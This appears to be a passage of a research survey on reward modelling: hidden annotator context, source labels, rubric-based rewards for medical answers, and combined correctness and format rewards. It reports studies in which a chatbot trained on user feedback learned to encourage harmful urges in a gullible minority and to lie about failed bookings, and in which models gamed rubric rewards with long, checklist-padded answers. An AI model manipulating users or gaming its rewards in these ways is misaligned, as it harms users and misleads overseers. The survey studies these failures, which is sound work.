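HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains comparisons made under two instructions. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, without indicating which instruction applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

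Their method for detecting such mixtures, distributional preference learning or DPL, gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. For each pair in which an annotator preferred $a$ to $b$, training minimizes

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

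where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If choices about similar answers conflict, the model can fit them by widening the distributions. A second version, categorical DPL, spreads probability over a fixed set of utility levels.

To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, the researchers calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]},$$

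the share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain. With normal distributions, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions thus detected the mixture without labels, but a developer needs something to compare the figure with, since 0.53 indicated a mixture in one version and a single instruction in the other.

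The table shows the results on jailbreaks and how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which reply to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The "cautious" rows score each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
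| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution works because a helpful but harmful reply tends to get scores with a high mean and a wide spread. Suppose such a reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest 1% of scores fall below about −2.7 for the harmful reply and −0.2 for the refusal, so caution favors the refusal. Without caution, DPL preferred harmful replies more often than the ordinary model did.

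Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test a reward model that used the labels. They acknowledge that a developer who knows which instruction applied could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them. HH-RLHF records the instruction, so they could have measured how much the label helps. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, which suggests that a good rule for combining the two models could have brought the rate below 13.4%. They also did not train a policy, so the figures measure how reward models rank prepared replies.

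DPL cannot recover missing intensities either. In the example with 60 and 40 annotators, A has the higher mean, but DPL fits the choices equally well whether the means are 0.25 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined standard deviation of 10.

Pooling datasets can hide context in the same way. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether people prefer replies that agree with the user. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of annotators from five countries, the margin was −2.3 points. A reward model trained on both, without labels showing which dataset each comparison came from, would blend two standards for correcting people. The researchers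 suggest that the difference comes partly from what each project asked its annotators to do.

### Inferring the source from a few judgments

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, try to infer the hidden context. Their method, VPL, has an encoder that reads several comparisons $C_h$ from one annotator $h$ and produces a distribution over a vector $z$, which acts as a learned source label. The reward model then scores an answer using both the answer and $z$. For a new comparison by the same annotator, training maximizes

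$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_h)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z) - r(x,y_r,z)\big)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the annotator's choice. The second keeps the distribution $q$ close to a fixed prior $p(z)$, which limits how much the vector can record about each annotator. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person was.

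Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored on several attributes. In the test with two types of user, one type always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. The table shows how often each reward model predicted a user's choice.

| Reward model | Two types, GPT-2 | Two types, Llama-2-7B | Four types, GPT-2 |
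|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.8% | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| DPL | 49.6% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 76.4% | 61.5% |

The researchers removed every pair on which all the users agreed. That left two equally common types of user who always disagreed, so the baselines, which had no information about the user, could be right only half the time. The result shows that a few comparisons can identify a user's type, but not how much this would help on ordinary data, where people often agree. On a simpler set of questions about pets that included agreements, the ordinary model reached 94.9% and VPL 100%. None of these language tests included a reward model given the user's true type, so it's unclear how close VPL came to matching one.

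Comparisons also don't determine the scale of each user's rewards, which made it hard to train one policy for many users. Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer the outcome to others in the data, which improved results in simulated robot tasks. This probability is a Borda count calculated for one user, and it puts everyone's rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1. That works well for serving each user separately. But if a developer averaged these rewards over the 60 and 40 annotators, A would win again, because the rescaled rewards don't show how strong the minority's preference is.

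*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) doesn't even use information about which judgments came from the same person. Its algorithm, POPL, looks for a set of reward functions, each of which satisfies a different group of compatible preferences. It starts with a random pool of candidates and shuffles the recorded preferences. It keeps only the candidates that rank the first pair correctly, then filters those by each later pair in turn, skipping any pair that would eliminate every remaining candidate. The survivor joins the next pool. After many selections, each with a new ordering, the algorithm makes small random changes to the pool and repeats the process.

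The researchers prove that if judgments contain no errors, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal, meaning here that no other policy satisfies all the same preferences plus at least one more. But real judgments contain errors, and a mistaken preference early in the ordering may eliminate the right candidate.

Keeping whole reward functions matters when an agent takes several steps. Suppose the first two of three steps are each worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, and the third is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. Taking the first two steps gives group 1 a total of 2 and group 2 nothing, while taking the last two gives each group 1. DPL would show the same spread of utilities for all three steps, so it could not distinguish the unequal plan from the equal one. POPL can, because each of its reward functions represents one consistent point of view.

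Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage disappears when the model gives a single answer. On the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, POPL rated the harmful reply higher 17.6% of the time when it averaged its reward functions and 15.0% when it used a low percentile. Its helpfulness accuracy was about 66% either way. On jailbreaks, POPL therefore does better than the ordinary model and about as well as cautious categorical DPL.

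*PrefMoE* (2026) uses a fixed number of reward sub-models, or experts, and learns how much weight to give each one. Using two experts instead of one improved results on simulated robots. In one task, one expert seemed to specialize in a stable gait and the other in moving forward. When the researchers corrupted an additional 30% of the labels, the method kept 88% of its performance, while an earlier method kept 74%. But a developer who trains two experts on unattributed feedback still has to work out whether they represent two groups of people, two instructions or a quirk of the data.

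### Teachers who make different numbers of mistakes

Annotators can also disagree because some are more careful than others, even when they share the same standard. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues assume one true reward and give each teacher a known reliability $\beta$, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula.

At each step, their algorithm predicts which teacher's answer would most improve its estimate of the reward, and asks that teacher. This works better than always asking the most reliable one. For example, a teacher with $\beta = 10$ picks the better item almost every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 2. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point and 88% when it is better by 2, so how often this teacher makes mistakes shows how large the difference is.

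This calculation requires the label, because the same vote means different things depending on which teacher cast it. It also requires knowing the teachers' reliability in advance. Choices depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in reward, so a careless teacher with strong preferences can be indistinguishable from a careful one with weak preferences.

Leaving out the labels does less damage if all teachers share one standard and make random mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. This turns a Borda count of $BC$ into $\eta\,BC + (1-\eta)/2$, which brings the scores closer together but keeps them in the same order. With enough data, the reward model would reach the same ranking, and labels would mainly reduce the amount of data needed. But the formula holds only if carelessness doesn't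 depend on the answers. If non-experts consistently prefer a confident tone, pooling their judgments with experts' judgments changes the ranking, and a label helps correct it.

A developer who treats every dissenter as unreliable risks discarding the views of people whose values differ. In the first example, a model that assumes one true reward and unknown annotator reliability would treat the 40 annotators' votes for B as mistakes. A fixed identity label would also miss changes within the same person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a person's judgments shift with their state while annotating.

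### When the policy knows who is judging

If the reward model uses source labels to fit each group's feedback and then averages the results, the policy has one target for everyone. But if the policy also receives a label showing who will judge each answer, it can raise its reward by telling each evaluator what they like to hear.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this risk. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a therapy chatbot, using ratings from simulated users who asked about urges such as taking drugs. Most users rated good advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urges. The prompt contained some background about each user. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else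 appropriate advice. This also happened when the background did not say that these users were gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in the model trained with 2% of such users. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. But in a different task, where the model had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering taught it to talk users out of booking instead.

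Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about its individual paid annotators, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them. That is a strong reason to keep source labels out of the policy's prompt. Leaving out the labels may not be enough when annotators write the prompts, because their wording can reveal who they are.

Finished models also appear to tailor their answers to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions that invited unwarranted agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had almost no effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles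 to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout. Both results suggest that models use information about the user once they have it, but neither shows that source labels in training cause the problem.

Some tailoring is desirable, such as giving short answers to users who like them. The danger is greatest when the same mechanism also adjusts facts or safety advice. Developers could limit this danger by letting the source of the feedback affect rewards for style while using a shared reward for accuracy and safety. The experiments on VPL did not test this division.

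### Keeping the judgments and shuffling the names

Training three reward models on the same judgments would directly measure what a source label contributes. The first would receive the true labels, the second would receive none, and the third would receive the labels shuffled at random among the judgments. The third is a useful control because it has the same extra input as the first, but its labels don't show who gave each judgment. No published experiment on language models appears to include this comparison.

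Shirali and colleagues came fairly close. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and relabelled HH-RLHF accordingly. In the anonymous version, a random type judged each pair. The other version used only pairs on which all three types agreed, because under the Bradley–Terry model

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y_2)}{P(\text{all prefer } y_1)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big),$$

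where $\Delta_u$ is now the utility of $y_2$ to type $u$ minus that of $y_1$. Unanimous choices therefore reveal the sum of the utilities, including their intensities. With Llama-3-8B, agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies trained directly on the preferences.

However, the researchers obtained the unanimous labels by repeatedly sampling all three types until they agreed. The second version therefore had different judgments and used far more of them, so the gain of about four points doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Their theory also shows why this approach would waste feedback from real people. With more than three types of user, any direct training loss that reliably finds the best policy has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type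 and averaging the scores, which would use all the data.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies in some HH-RLHF pairs. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between one reward model's scores for the two replies. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% swapped. Shuffling source labels could have a very different effect, because every individual preference would remain correct.

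A shuffling experiment would be most informative if people from every group judged the same prompts. If one group judged only medical questions and another only jokes, the reward model could predict the source from the prompt, and removing the label would appear to make no difference.

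## Medical answers scored against a checklist

A source label records who made a judgment, but not what standard that person applied. A rubric spells out the standard as a checklist for a judge model. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. They still have to combine the judge's verdicts into one reward, usually by adding them up. In the main experiment below, summing the verdicts produced worse medical answers than asking the judge for a single overall score.

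### From a checklist to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The table shows the criteria for that question, except for one small penalty, and the points two hypothetical answers would earn.

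| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 14 | 10 |

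Answer A wins even though it doesn't give the dose the question asked for. The researchers used simpler weights in training (1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones), but A would still win with those weights.

They compared two ways to compute the reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives each criterion a verdict $c_j$ of 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

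$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The policy trains on a single number with either aggregation method.

The overall rating gave the best results. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune, and wrote that weighted sums "can be brittle". They tested medical answers on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, a policy trained on overall ratings scored 23.9% when the judge rated without a checklist and 35.9% when it used one. Written criteria therefore helped even when the judge returned only one number. The checklist also improved results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that uses no rubric.

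However, HealthBench itself adds up points from a checklist, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation. A policy that learned to mention many checklist items would score well even if its answers had become less useful.

### More items covered, less suitable answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for this problem with held-out criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical prompts with roughly 30 criteria each. They used the GRPO algorithm, with the weighted sum as the reward.

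They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a shorter list of criteria that physicians agreed on for many conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training did not use these criteria.

Averaged over three training runs, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved the model along the way, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

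After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not get lost in a wordy answer.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged these results, had not supplied the training rewards. When it compared medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs where it had a clear preference. GPT-5.6-luna, from another developer, did so in 94%. No clinicians rated the trained models' answers, but on existing HealthBench answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as closely as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was wider on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 versus 0.57).

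### Why a sum favours easy criteria

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$, and let $W$ be the total weight. If all the weights are positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}.$$

Meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet and whatever else the answer contains. If a given amount of training can raise $p_i$ by $a_i$, using it on criterion $i$ increases the reward by $w_i a_i / W$. When the weights are equal, the reward therefore increases most from training on the criteria that are easiest to improve. For example, a small model can quickly learn to add a reminder to drink fluids but may lack the medical reasoning to recognize an emergency, so training it to add the reminder would increase the reward more.

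The weights in the training rubrics did not always correct for this. In one prompt, a user described neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric gave 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed the accident, which the user had already said.

Now suppose that the criteria come in groups, and that a group earns its combined weight $W_k$ only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent,

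$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{1}{W}\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \in k,\, j \ne i} p_j .$$

The value of meeting one criterion now depends on how often the model meets the others in its group. For example, a group might have three criteria of weight 1: an emergency referral that the model gets right 20% of the time, and two reminders that it each includes 50% of the time. Leaving out the common factor $1/W$, the expected reward under the sum rises at a rate of 1 with the probability of meeting any one criterion. Under group scoring, that rate is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the referral but only 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 for each reminder, so improving on the criterion that the model fails most often raises the reward fastest.

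Larger groups of criteria are harder to pass in full. If a model's answers meet each of ten independent criteria 80% of the time, only 11% of them meet all ten. If every answer in a GRPO batch for one prompt fails, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The same criteria without the sum

The researchers tried three alternatives to the sum. The first sorted the original criteria into two to five groups and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The second asked for one overall score based on the original checklist.

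The third method, ProRubric, is their own. A language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, ending with a condition that makes an answer fail. For the car accident, one group covers recognizing an emergency, and an answer fails it by presenting the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
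| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, most failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| One rewritten group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

All the alternatives scored better than the sum on both measures, but none came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. Among the alternatives, the single large group had the lowest coverage, and about two thirds of its GRPO batches contained identical rewards, as the calculation above suggests.

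The overall score beat the sum by 10.7 points of appropriateness, and by 18.1 points with Qwen3-8B, even though it discarded every individual verdict. This counts against the idea that feedback should stay separate. Song and colleagues found no difference when they split an overall judgment of summaries into three scores and averaged them, but here splitting the judgment into about 30 verdicts and adding them made the results worse.

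The judge still read the separate criteria before giving its overall score. The experiment did not test a judge scoring medical answers without a checklist, so we cannot tell whether the written criteria themselves helped or hurt appropriateness. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest written criteria help, at least with coverage.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rule for combining verdicts. The formula for groups multiplies separate verdicts, but the judge actually saw each group as a whole, was told that everything in it must hold, and returned one verdict. The alternatives to the sum therefore changed the judge's task as well as the combining rule. A cleaner test would reuse the separate verdicts from the sum and multiply them within each group.

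An audit before training partly shows what the judge did. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Sum | Original groups | Overall score | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
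| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The sum gave a large reward for merely naming an item, and the other rewards did not. Deleting the key advice lowered each reward only slightly. For the groups, this may be because the untrained model rarely completed a group and so had little reward to lose. The overall score fell when an answer recommended an unnecessary test, although there was no criterion against it. The judge seems to have penalized faults that weren't on the checklist, which may explain part of the overall score's advantage.

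### Length, judge, weights and drift

Long answers could explain the low appropriateness score, so the researchers halved the response limit for the summed reward. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control alone does not rule out length as the cause. Comparing rewards gives stronger evidence against length, because the model trained on overall scores wrote only about 9% less than the model trained on the sum, yet scored far higher.

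The effect also persisted with a different judge. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored the untrained model 33.7, the main alternatives between 20.3 and 22.4, and the sum-trained model 14.4. It ranked the original groups above the rewritten ones, so the order among the alternatives is less certain than their advantage over the sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the ProRubric groups, which could have favoured them, but groups written by another model gave similar appropriateness.

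The researchers next tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave none to formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was slightly lower than before, at 25.3. Weights may also have less predictable effects than developers expect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet criteria can be wide for one criterion and narrow for another. Two criteria with equal weights then contribute unequally to the reward, even if the judge is right about both.

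With the sum as the reward, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. With a penalty one quarter as large, appropriateness was 27.9. Combining this smaller penalty with the rewritten groups gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, a better compromise than either remedy achieved alone. Another method kept the sum and showed the model parts of the rubric as guidance during training, but it did no better than the sum alone.

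Ordinary fine-tuning had the best medical results. The researchers trained a model to imitate example answers from the same rubric collection, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. The researchers conclude that the data did harm only when used as a summed reward. But choosing the best of six answers also optimizes against a rubric much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does, and the answers may have come from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model did worse on some other tests. The 8B version lost 12 points on GPQA, while the models trained with the summed reward and with ProRubric each gained about 7.

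### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained models for three other kinds of task. They compared the models on 200 prompts per domain, using four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and includes only helpful material. The table gives the change from the untrained 4B model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
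| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The audit explains some of these differences. In medicine, naming an item without analysis raised the summed score 32% as much as adding real but unrequested substance did. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and naming an item produced no detectable increase in science or writing. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't supply just by using the right term. But unrequested substance still raised the score in science, so the model covered more and became less focused.

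In dialogue, using an overall score or the original groups helped about as much as rewriting the groups. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5 points. Changing how the verdicts are combined is therefore not enough in every domain. The science rubrics also averaged 7.5 criteria per question instead of about 30, so the difference in results may not be due to the subject.

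Some of the declines are open to dispute. When the judges compared whole responses without a rubric, both chose the trained model's dialogue answers. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always chose the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained one. The paper gives no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

### Failures that the checklist leaves out

A few months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had found a similar reversal and attributed it to the criteria (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with summed rubric rewards, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three more advanced models evaluated the results.

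With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, more of the credit the model gained was unwarranted as training went on. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. Later, it rejected 65%. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The reversal occurred even with better judging. The panel preferred the strong-judge model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

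Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% concerned things to avoid or claims whose truth the judge had to verify. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational and ran each training setup only once. They also summed the criteria every time, so their results fit either explanation.

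*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording fixed, so it is stronger evidence that the reward's form matters. But grouping the original criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the overall score recovered 38%, so much of the loss could still come from missing criteria.

In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every checklist, asking the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the sum, from 36.7 to 44.1 with the overall score, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten groups. Adding the criterion and replacing the sum together raised appropriateness by almost as much as their separate gains combined, which suggests that the missing criterion and the sum are largely separate problems.

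The new criterion closely resembles the physician criteria used for evaluation, so this is not a clean test of unstated failures. The training judge also applied the criterion unreliably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the criterion and rated 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

Asking an AI model to write more negative criteria may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common mistakes from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that these AI-written criteria were too vague to catch a model's actual mistakes. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list.

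### Criteria that depend on one another

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group treats those criteria as equally necessary. In many rubrics, though, one criterion makes sense only if another is met. For example, an answer should get little credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark such dependencies in advance. If criterion $i$ depends on criterion $j$, their method, GEAR, replaces the judge's score $p_i$ with

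$$\hat q_i = p_i\big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda\big),$$

where $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of criterion $j$ and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if $j$ fails completely. For a strong dependency, $\lambda$ is 0.2. An answer with 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.1 for factual accuracy keeps only 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, of the evidence credit. The reward is still a weighted sum, but of the adjusted scores.

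Policies trained with a plain sum averaged 66.5 across three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law. Writing the dependencies into the criteria before summing raised the average to 70.2, about half of the gain from GEAR, which averaged 73.3. In a blind comparison, human annotators preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of the pairs that were not ties, but they judged how well the answers followed the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

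A stricter approach cancels the whole reward when an answer fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. An answer gets nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, it gets the weighted sum of its criterion scores. On 15 benchmarks, the method beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the judge checked criteria and rescaled the scores, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from cancelling rewards.

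In other comparisons, strict gates scored lower than sums. When Lv and colleagues used their dependencies as all-or-nothing conditions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.0, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, tested a veto rule and a rule based mainly on the lowest score. With Qwen3-8B, both averaged about 54 on six benchmarks, while weighted sums reached 58 to 59. The sums also did better on HealthBench. A method that kept shifting weight toward criteria the model had not yet met averaged 60.

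These results show that a gate can easily be too strict, but they do not necessarily contradict the medical experiment, since HealthBench's usual score measures coverage and neither paper used the held-out physician criteria. With a gate, a judge's mistake about one criterion can cancel the credit for everything that depends on it. Small groups of related criteria limit this loss, as does GEAR's partial reduction of credit. ProRubric worked about as well when each group could earn partial credit, which suggests that the medical gains did not depend on an all-or-nothing rule.

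### Credit for content that isn't there

No rule for combining verdicts can help much if the individual verdicts are wrong. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example in which a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

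To measure this problem, the researchers took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted everything needed to meet it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. With such a judge, an answer that omits a required action can score as high as one that includes it.

Lenient judging probably contributed to the medical results too. On 27.5% of the physician criteria, a judge from the same family as the reward judge passed the untrained model's answer but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training on the sum, this share rose to about 45%.

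Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. They also revise unclear criteria during training, give more weight to those the model often fails, and test whether a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

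Compared with GRPO and a fixed rubric, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, from 72.4% to 78.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 70.0% to 76.8% with Qwen3-8B. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, removing only the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of about one point could be chance.

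## Correctness rewards combined with brevity, format and speed

In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer, count its tokens and time the code, so a lenient judge is less of a concern than in medicine. Developers often add a small reward for brevity, format or speed to the reward for a correct answer, and the extra reward is usually much easier to earn. In several experiments from 2026, models trained on the sum learned to give short, tidy answers that were wrong. Keeping the rewards separate a little longer before combining them prevented this in some experiments and made no difference in others.

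### Normalizing each reward before adding

GRPO can lose further information when it normalizes the summed rewards. Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt and can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double and the advantages stay the same, so an answer that earns both points gets no more reinforcement than one that earns a single point.

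Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to avoid this by normalizing each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The table compares the two methods. Each pair of scores lists correctness first, then format.

| First answer | Second answer | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0] | [1,0] | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| [0,0] | [1,1] | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
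| [1,0] | [0,1] | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO distinguishes the first two cases. In the third, a correct but untidy answer still ties with a tidy but wrong one. In another example, two answers earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, and Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives all three nonzero advantages. With equal weights, however, each answer's two normalized scores cancel out. Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every answer in a group earns exactly one of two rewards.

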